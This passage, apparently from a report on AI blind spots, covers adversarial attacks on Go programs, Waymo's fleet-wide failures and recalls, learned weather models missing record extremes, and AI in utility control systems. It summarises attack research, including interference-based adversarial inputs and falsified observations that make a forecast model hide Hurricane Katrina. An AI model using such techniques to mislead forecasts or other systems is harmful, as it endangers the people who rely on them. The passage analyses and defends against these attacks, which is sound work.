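The second term, interference, is usually small because few features are present at once in a normal input. But an adversary can look for an input that activates many features together. If 40 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with feature j and a strength of 0.5, their combined interference is 1, the same as if feature j were fully present.

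Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks with a narrow layer that forced features to share neurons (superposition). They calculated the most effective attack from how the features overlapped, and a standard search method found almost the same attacks. As the networks' feature arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on image classifiers showed the patterns that the theory predicts. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons.

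In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that small networks became more vulnerable as they used more superposition, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They found indirect signs that it also did so in a larger image classifier. They could not check whether reducing superposition would make that classifier more robust, because no method exists for controlling superposition in real models.

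Neither study tested a Go program. Their theory best fits attacks that make many tiny changes to an image, each meaningless to a person. The circular attack uses one large pattern that people can recognise, describe and copy. Superposition may contribute to the problem in Go, but the rarity of rings in training is a simpler explanation with more evidence.

### Whether stronger programs will solve the problem

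KataGo's official networks provide a rough test of whether the weakness disappears as programs improve. Between June 2022 and May 2024, their estimated training compute almost doubled, from about 21,700 to 41,500 GPU-days, and they also received adversarial training. A new adversary, whose total compute was only about a tenth of KataGo's, could still beat the later network in most games.

Tseng and colleagues ran a cleaner test with their transformer and a small convolutional network, neither of which had adversarial training. They saved copies of both throughout training and measured how well each copy played ordinary Go and how often it lost to the original circular adversary. The stronger copies lost to the adversary more often. The weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of going away. At least up to the level of top professionals, getting better at Go did not remove the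 weakness and may have made it worse.

Enough capability would presumably remove the vulnerability eventually, because a program that played perfectly would have no blind spots. Results on small boards hint at this. Wu considers Go on an 8-by-8 board tentatively solved, and the new circular and gift attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11. But the researchers do not expect AI systems to perform almost perfectly on complicated real-world tasks, so they concentrated on the full-sized board.

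The May 2024 network is the newest in these published tests. KataGo released the first of a larger series of networks in the same month, but the researchers left it out because supporting it would have required more engineering work. In 2026 KataGo moved to transformers as well. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but it does not mention rings.

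These newer programs are strong in ordinary play. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in 2026, he received two free stones and extra time to make the match roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). It is unknown whether a circular attack still works on the 2026 networks. Training a new adversary against them would test this.

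## Robotaxi fleets that are safer than human drivers and stall together

Researchers found the weaknesses of Go programs by searching for them, but those of robotaxis have emerged in ordinary use, during power cuts, storms and roadworks. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has an unusually full public record of successes and failures. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers do, but a single event can stop many of them at once.

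### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's Safety Impact page compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
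|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have been in about 58. They were in 841 fewer crashes that injured anyone. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo's cars avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where they had 15 instead of an expected 404. The smallest percentage reduction was in front-to-rear crashes, where they had 88 instead of an expected 169.

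Waymo did this analysis itself. Its researchers calculated human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in each area. They counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more common in the dense parts of a city. They also raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. They did not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

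Waymo has an interest in the result of such a study, but its crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks Waymo has driven far enough for a direct comparison with human drivers and that similar results in different cities strengthen the comparison, according to ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*.

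ArenaEV also objects that the human average includes old cars without modern safety technology. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, described on the Safety Impact page, suggests this makes little difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent-model cars.

The average for human drivers includes drunk, tired and distracted ones, so Waymo's record shows that its cars are much safer than typical drivers. Researchers make a stronger claim for Go programs, that they beat the best humans. Waymo has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, and it does not yet publish a comparison for freeways. The figures also measure only crashes, so they leave out a robotaxi that blocks an intersection for an hour, even if an ambulance is waiting behind it.

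### A power cut and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars' software was programmed to treat dark signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it has chosen the safest action. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some cars stayed stopped while they waited for a response, which added to the congestion.

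A backlog of requests can build quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If five arrive each minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. If the rate triples to 15, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour.

A small power cut gives little warning of this, because delays stay short until requests exceed what the staff can handle. Waymo set up its confirmation checks when it was operating on a smaller scale, and it reports that they worked well in smaller outages. Each request was a sensible precaution for the individual car, but the fleet failed because all the cars relied on the same group of people.

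Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first. That may be difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. If the update works, cars should request help less often in the next power cut, but it also leaves more of the judgement to the software. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. This explanation suits Waymo, but it is also plausible, since nearly a third of the city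 had lost power and police were directing traffic by hand.

### Flat batteries and lit fireworks

On the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them away (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). One resident sat in traffic for two hours, and people got out of their cars to shout at the empty vehicles.

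A flat battery will stop a robotaxi even if its driving software has no blind spots, just as it would stop a human driver's car. These failures can still be correlated, because cars stuck in the same jam all use up their charge without being able to reach a charger. Better driving software would not help much, but the operator could keep more charge in reserve before a big event or send fewer cars to it.

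That same weekend, Waymo cars also made what looks more like a driving-software error. At least two cars, one of them carrying passengers, drove over fireworks burning in the road, and one car caught fire. Either the software did not detect the fireworks or it treated them as safe to drive over. Most human drivers would have stopped or steered around them.

### Closed freeway lanes

The clearest evidence of a shared software defect comes from freeway construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes intended to help the cars notice closures.

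On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo says that each car's software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. In the second case, a rule that normally makes the car safer sent it towards people working on the road. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who described a car that "blasted through cones" and swerved around huge trucks.

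Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. The recall was a software update, which Waymo installed between 16 and 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more if a car entered a zone anyway. This helps when one car is lost, but the December power cut had shown that remote help can run short when many cars need it at once. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and was due to return to those in the Bay Area around the end of July.

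In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. That same week, another seemed to try to get past a traffic break, in which police slow all lanes of a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. A spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and noted that they came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

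The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Eleven entries into closed lanes led to the freeway recall, and Waymo had no final repair for it at the end of November (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

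The attempts to repair KataGo went similarly, with a fix for the known cases followed by more failures of the same general type. The comparison is loose, because nobody was searching for new ways to get Waymo's cars into closed lanes, and the November failures may have had a different cause from the May ones. But the June update clearly did not fix the general problem of cars entering closed lanes.

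There is similar doubt about a repair for school buses. Software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025 could drive past a stopped school bus, and Waymo began replacing it on 5 November. No collisions resulted, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and the pedestrian detection systems kept working as the cars passed the buses. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said that every car had the new software. The repair was therefore incomplete, although it may have had some effect, since the period after it was much longer than the period before.

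### Flood water

Waymo's problems with floods began on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the filing for the resulting recall of 3,791 vehicles, warns that a car can lose control in such water. The sensors had detected the hazard, so the error was in how the software responded.

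Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood, and applied these limits to all the affected cars on the same day. It was still working on a permanent repair when it filed the report in May.

When a storm flooded streets across San Francisco on 18 November, several Waymo robotaxis stopped and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. On Oak Street, water spouting from manholes had covered two lanes, and a Waymo car halted in front of it and blocked one of the only lanes still open, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand because of the forecast, but that at around 11 a.m. it suspended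 all service in San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay.

Stopping is usually the safest thing a car can do when its software cannot determine how deep the water is. But it can cause a traffic jam if the car is in the last open lane or if many cars stop at once.

Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service from Monday 23 November, before the next storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing prevents stranded cars, but the whole service then disappears whenever the forecast is bad enough. San Francisco can manage without it because people still have buses, trains and their own cars.

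### The same average with very different bad days

A simple calculation shows why a fleet's average record is a poor guide to failures like these. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each out of service 1% of the time. If the cars fail independently, about 10 are out at once. More than 20 are out on fewer than one day in 500, and the chance that 100 are out together is less than one in 10⁶⁰.

Now suppose the cars never fail separately, but a shared trigger stops all of them on 1% of days. Average availability is still 99%, but the whole fleet now stops on three or four days a year.

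Real fleets fall between these extremes. If each of N cars is out of service with probability p, the number out at once has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of

√( N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ] )

Here ρ is the correlation between the outages of any two cars, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For the 1,000 cars, the standard deviation is about 3 when ρ is 0 and almost 100 when ρ is 1. Even when ρ is 0.1, it is about 32, ten times as large as for independent cars.

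A correlation of 0.1 could arise if nine-tenths of each car's downtime came from separate breakdowns and one-tenth from a shared trigger. On an ordinary day about nine cars would be out, and on one day in 1,000 all of them would be. Such a fleet has a 69% chance of going a year without a total stoppage. After a first year without one, its operator could easily conclude that the cars fail independently.

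Waymo's failures were only partly correlated. During the power cut, many of its cars kept crossing intersections with dark traffic signals while others stopped. How far a failure spread also depended on its cause. A power cut or a storm affects one region, so the San Francisco outage did not strand cars in Phoenix, but a defect in shared software affects every car that runs it. The construction-zone recall covered every Waymo car that could drive itself on a freeway.

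### Whether fewer injuries should decide the matter

A natural objection is that human drivers have blind spots too. They drink, speed, look at their phones and fall asleep, and they injure far more people per mile than Waymo's cars do. On this view, avoiding hundreds of injuries is worth some blocked streets, and more people would die if robotaxis were kept off the road until they could handle every odd situation. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled this choice in a study that Waymo cites, and found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

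The usual reply is that human errors are less correlated. When one driver misreads a row of cones, the driver behind may read it correctly, because the two have different habits and experience. The second driver may also notice the first one's mistake and avoid it. On 18 May, seven cars with the same software made the same kind of mistake. Human crashes also happen at a fairly steady rate, so hospitals, insurers and towing companies can plan for them more easily than for a thousand failures in one afternoon.

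Human errors are not fully independent, however. Many people may drive drunk on the same holiday night, and fog or ice can cause dozens of drivers to make mistakes on the same stretch of road. The July gridlock trapped human drivers as well as robotaxis. But human drivers don't share software, so no single update can give every driver in a country the same new weakness overnight.

The injury record so far clearly favours Waymo. When its fleet was driving a little over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or roughly 45 a year. Shared failures would have to cause another 45 such crashes a year to cancel that benefit, and nothing reported about the incidents above suggests a number near that. The injury figures would include any injuries from shared failures on city streets up to June 2026, but they do not cover the freeway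 incidents and they end before the November floods.

If a shared defect led one in a hundred of Waymo's 4,488 cars to cause a serious crash on the same day, there would be about 45 crashes, as many as the fleet was preventing in a year. This is only an illustration, and such a day is unlikely because a car that misreads a situation can still brake for a person in front of it, as the school-bus filing suggests, and the remaining cars would probably stop before all of them met the same conditions. But 271 million miles of driving cannot rule it out, because an event that strikes the whole fleet once in ten years may not have happened yet.

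Shared software and central control also allow a faster response. Waymo updated nearly 4,000 cars in two weeks, which is faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. New California rules allow emergency officials to electronically request that a fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Central control is less useful when the fleet is already stuck in traffic, and a fast update helps only if the new software fixes the problem.

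The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Injury rates show whether passengers and pedestrians are safer with Waymo's cars on the road, and at present they appear to be. But injury rates are a poor measure of whether ambulances could still get through a city during a disaster if robotaxis made up most of its traffic. No city has that many robotaxis yet, so the incidents in San Francisco show the effect of a fleet far outnumbered by human drivers. Regulators can weigh injury rates and emergency access differently on different roads. California's order took Waymo's cars off freeways, where they had repeatedly entered construction zones, and left them on city streets, where the evidence that they prevent injuries is strongest.

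## Weather models that win on average and miss record extremes

Weather models are easier to test than robotaxi fleets because researchers can check their forecasts against many past records at once, while a fleet's weak points emerge one incident at a time. Learned models now beat the best conventional forecasts on average, but researchers disagree about how well these models predict weather more extreme than any in their training data.

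### How learned models work and who runs them

Both kinds of model usually start from an analysis, a best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Forecasting centres produce it by adjusting a recent short-range forecast to fit new observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations, a process called data assimilation. A physics-based model then solves the equations of atmospheric motion step by step on a global grid.

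A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. One example, FourCastNet, takes 20 variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The network learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Once trained, learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

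The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both learned and physics-based weather models. Its learned model, the AIFS, became fully operational in February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). On 12 May 2026 the centre upgraded the AIFS together with its physics-based model, the IFS (ECMWF, 2026). The US weather agency NOAA also runs both kinds, and it made its main learned model by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025).

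Learned weather models do very well on ordinary measures. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports wave height errors about 10% smaller than those of the IFS. NOAA's learned ensemble, a set of forecasts used to estimate uncertainty, gives skilful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than its physics-based ensemble, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). A hybrid that combines the two ensembles performs better than either.

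Grid operators use these forecasts to estimate how much power solar and wind farms will produce, and airlines and farmers use them to plan around the weather. Emergency services rely on them most before storms and heatwaves, when they may have to evacuate people.

### An upgrade that made forecasts worse

The AIFS starts each forecast from the analysis that the physics-based system produces. When ECMWF prepared its 2026 upgrade, it improved the physics-based system, which changed the analysis. Clare and colleagues report that the old AIFS then did noticeably worse, with errors in air temperature near the ground up to 20% larger. The new analysis described the same atmosphere, but its numbers no longer had the same statistical patterns as the training data.

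ECMWF responded to this distribution shift by training the new AIFS further on several months of data from the upgraded system. The loss of accuracy disappeared almost everywhere, but Arctic temperatures remained slightly worse, probably because the extra data included little winter sea ice.

ECMWF knew when this shift would happen and could produce examples of it in advance, but a record-breaking heatwave has no scheduled date, and the training data contain no local examples of heat that extreme.

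### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any later value beyond those limits as a record.

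The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for many of them.

Over the whole year, all three learned models predicted wind better than HRES, and all but Pangu-Weather predicted temperature better. On record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), with the largest advantage in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record, as if each model had a soft upper limit. The researchers found the same pattern in 2018.

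The learned models also tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. Consulting all three would therefore have protected a forecaster less than consulting three models with independent errors.

Such failures barely change an average score because records are so rare. The test covered about 179 million combinations of place and time in 2020, and fewer than one in 1,000 was a heat record. If a model's typical error were 2°C everywhere, doubling it to 4°C on those records would raise the overall error (the square root of the mean squared error) only from 2.000°C to about 2.003°C.

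### Two explanations for the missed records

One explanation is that the AI models' training data contained no examples of record-breaking weather, so nothing in training forced them to behave sensibly beyond the range of past weather. A physics-based model uses the same equations whether or not the weather breaks a record.

Another explanation is that these models tend to predict averages. Each gives a single forecast, and developers often train such models to minimise squared error. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 35°C or 41°C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38°C, although neither outcome is 38°C. A physics-based run simulates one possible course of the weather, which can include the extreme.

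A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Let y be a day's actual departure from normal temperature, and let s be the departure that a single physics-based run predicts. Assume that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5°C and that their correlation ρ is 0.9. Given s, the forecast with the smallest mean squared error is ρs, which is slightly closer to normal than s. On days with an actual departure of y, the physics-based run predicts ρy on average, while the error-minimising forecast averages ρ²y.

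| | Physics-based run | Error-minimising forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error over all days | 2.24°C | 2.18°C |
| Average shortfall when it is 15°C above normal | 1.5°C | 2.9°C |
| Average shortfall when it is 20°C above normal | 2.0°C | 3.8°C |

The forecast that is better over all days is therefore worse on the hottest ones, and it underpredicts temperatures by more as the heat becomes more extreme. This resembles what Zhang and colleagues found, but the calculation involves no failure to extrapolate.

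In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing an estimated average with a single physics-based run is unfair. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues made the same objection that month in *Beyond the record*, and added that the choice of reference data can reverse the result for temperature. Zhang and colleagues had mainly judged the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts, all three learned models beat HRES on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES beat them when it was ECMWF's analysis. HRES had smaller errors on wind records with either reference.

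Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same ECMWF analysis as HRES, and HRES still performed better. They also acknowledged that training on squared error smooths out peaks, but expected models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

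Sun and colleagues tested the first explanation. They trained FourCastNet on several versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, five times on each. One version was complete, and another left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly meant removing all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. A control version left out the same amount of data, chosen at random, but kept those storms.

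The researchers then tested each model on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all of which fell below 970 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The models trained on strong cyclones somewhat underestimated these storms but followed their development fairly well. The models without that training predicted that the storms would stop strengthening at around 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

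For Hurricane Lee in 2023, these models forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in their output indicated the error. Yet they scored about as well as the other models on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks.

Averaging cannot explain the difference, because every version had the same design and training objective. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a failure to extrapolate than the comparison with HRES is. But it tested only one kind of weather and one fairly old model, because repeating the training with a newer model would have cost much more.

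The models did generalise from one ocean basin to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the models could still predict strong cyclones in that basin with some skill. In 3 of 13 Western Pacific cases, they did as well as models trained on the full dataset. Training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help the models predict strong tropical cyclones, because different physical processes drive the two kinds of storm.

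A model may be able to forecast a local record if it has learned from similar weather elsewhere. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a possible example. A map of broken local records may therefore overstate how much of the weather is new to a global model.

A storm of familiar strength can still be hard for AI models to forecast if it behaves unusually. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 more accurately than physics-based models overall, but less accurately for the few storms that turned suddenly.

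### Learned ensembles narrow the gap

Newer learned models produce ensembles, so they can assign some probability to a record even when their average forecast stays below it. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two of these models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a simple statistical correction, since weather services rarely use raw output.

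The forecast probabilities were scored with the Brier score, the mean of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record happened and 0 if it did not. The table shows how much each system improved on the raw physics-based ensemble three days ahead, and how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records | Heat records hotter than every forecast |
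|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles gave the best probabilities, but the simple correction matched them at avoiding complete misses of records. The result also depends on which dataset defines the records. ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contained about 796,000, but only about 317,000 appeared in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage and sometimes did worse than the physics-based ensemble.

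At 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles did better than the raw physics-based ensemble but still missed about half of the records. Station records exceeded every learned forecast 50–52% of the time, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses may come from comparing a single station with a whole grid cell.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. In two-day forecasts, all four scored better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, and three scored better on wind records. The learned ensembles' advantage on heat grew as the margin above the old record increased.

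Much of the improvement on heat came from fewer false alarms. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the gain at the record threshold came from cases where no record was broken. At the largest margin, its forecasts for the heat records that did happen were 17.9% worse than the physics-based ones, although there were only 28 such cases. Fewer false alarms make warnings more credible, but they do not help people when a forecast misses a record heatwave. By contrast, WeatherNext 2's error score for the cold records that happened at the same margin was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

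Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble. But it underestimated their strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to ECMWF's analysis. An emergency planner relying on WeatherNext 2 might therefore have a better idea of where a storm will hit but underestimate its winds.

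These studies weaken the general claim that learned models cannot predict records, especially for temperature. They do not overturn the result of Sun and colleagues, because none of them tested a model trained without extremes. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out problems with extrapolation.

Developers could also add simulated extremes to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Such simulated storms might fill gaps in the record if they are realistic and resemble the ones that eventually occur.

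### False observations

An adversary might also cause forecast errors that ordinary weather would not. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck found in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) that small false changes to weather data could mislead GenCast, a learned ensemble model from Google. In simulations using past weather, the changes made GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain that never came. They could also hide real disasters, and in one case the forecast no longer showed Hurricane Katrina striking New Orleans.

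Changing about 0.1% of the measurements was enough. The researchers compare this to tampering with the data from one satellite. The changes looked like ordinary measurement noise, and even under ideal conditions, a statistical test would have detected at most about 3% of them.

The attack assumed that the adversary had a complete copy of the model, which is realistic when developers publish it, and could alter the data that went into the forecast. In practice, that would mean repeatedly corrupting a source such as a satellite's measurements, because weather centres keep updating their forecasts with new observations. Imgrund and colleagues think this is probably beyond ordinary criminals but possible for a state, which might even operate the satellite.

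The simulation also simplified the task. The researchers changed the finished analysis, whereas a real adversary could change only some of the observations that go into it. They also used a coarse grid and an ensemble of only five forecasts. Because they attacked only GenCast, the experiment does not show whether a physics-based model would be harder to attack this way. Keeping a model private would help, because an outsider would get only one trial per forecast. With a new forecast every 12 hours, 1,000 trials would take about 500 days.

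Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of learned models unless forecasters can fully trust the data. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a simulated attack on one model, given how much better the learned forecasts often are. But the result is a good reason to test models against false data before relying on them.

### Running both kinds of model

Many forecasters would say that nobody has to rely on a learned model alone. ECMWF and NOAA run both learned and physics-based models, and Zhang and colleagues call it "vital" to keep funding and running both in parallel. If a learned model underestimates a storm because its training data included none as strong, a physics-based model may still predict the storm's strength.

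Side-by-side forecasts, however, give less protection than they seem to. When the two disagree, someone has to decide which to believe, and the learned model is usually more accurate. A forecaster who has learned to trust it may be most likely to overrule the physics-based model when that model is right. Imgrund and colleagues also point out that checking the physics-based model only after an extreme forecast would fail if an adversary had hidden the extreme, because there would be no extreme forecast to prompt the check.

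Both kinds of model also start from the same analysis, so an error in it, whether accidental or deliberate, can affect both forecasts. Agreement between the forecasts is therefore better evidence against a blind spot in the learned model than against bad data.

If budgets tighten, an agency may find it hard to justify running a physics-based model alongside a learned one, since the physics-based forecast is more expensive and usually less accurate. According to TechSpot, NOAA's main learned model uses 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart and finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes. The 0.3% figure excludes the energy used in training. NOAA's administrator cited lower cost as one of the new models' benefits in an agency announcement.

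Neither centre appears to be abandoning physics-based forecasting. ECMWF (2026) plans another version of the IFS for the second quarter of 2027 and further development around its next supercomputer. Its learned model also needs the physics-based system to produce the analysis, so ECMWF could not simply switch that system off. This may change. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes the centre's experiments with learned models that forecast directly from observations. If these models succeed, the technical reason for keeping the physics-based system will weaken, and its value as a check on rare events will have to justify more of the cost.

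Countries that cannot afford a supercomputer face a different choice. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald argues that learned models could give them accurate forecasts of their own for the first time. These countries would have no physics-based model to run alongside a learned one, but they could still consult the forecasts ECMWF publishes openly. They would then depend on a few large centres continuing to fund those forecasts.

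## AI in power and water control

Power and water utilities so far mostly use AI to forecast, inspect and advise. A bad forecast causes an outage only if people or machines act on it and nothing later in the process compensates for the mistake. The danger of a blind spot therefore depends on where in the control system the AI is used.

### The layers of industrial control

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue Model, which sorts them into levels by how close they are to the physical process. In a system that pumps water into a tower, for example, a sensor at level 0 measures the height of the water and a motor drives the pump. At level 1, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer near the pump, starts the motor when the water falls below one mark and stops it when the water rises above another.

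At level 2, operators in a control room watch the pump on a screen and can change the marks or take over by hand. The screens are part of either a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which typically covers sites spread over a wide area, or a distributed control system (DCS), which typically runs one plant. Level 3 coordinates the whole site and stores its past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks, used for work such as billing and planning.

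CISA and ASD's ACSC list uses of AI at each level in their joint guidance.

| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Provides the data for training models and spotting unusual readings |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | Control-room systems | Finding early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
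| 3 | Site-wide systems | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving workflows, analysing operations and detecting threats |

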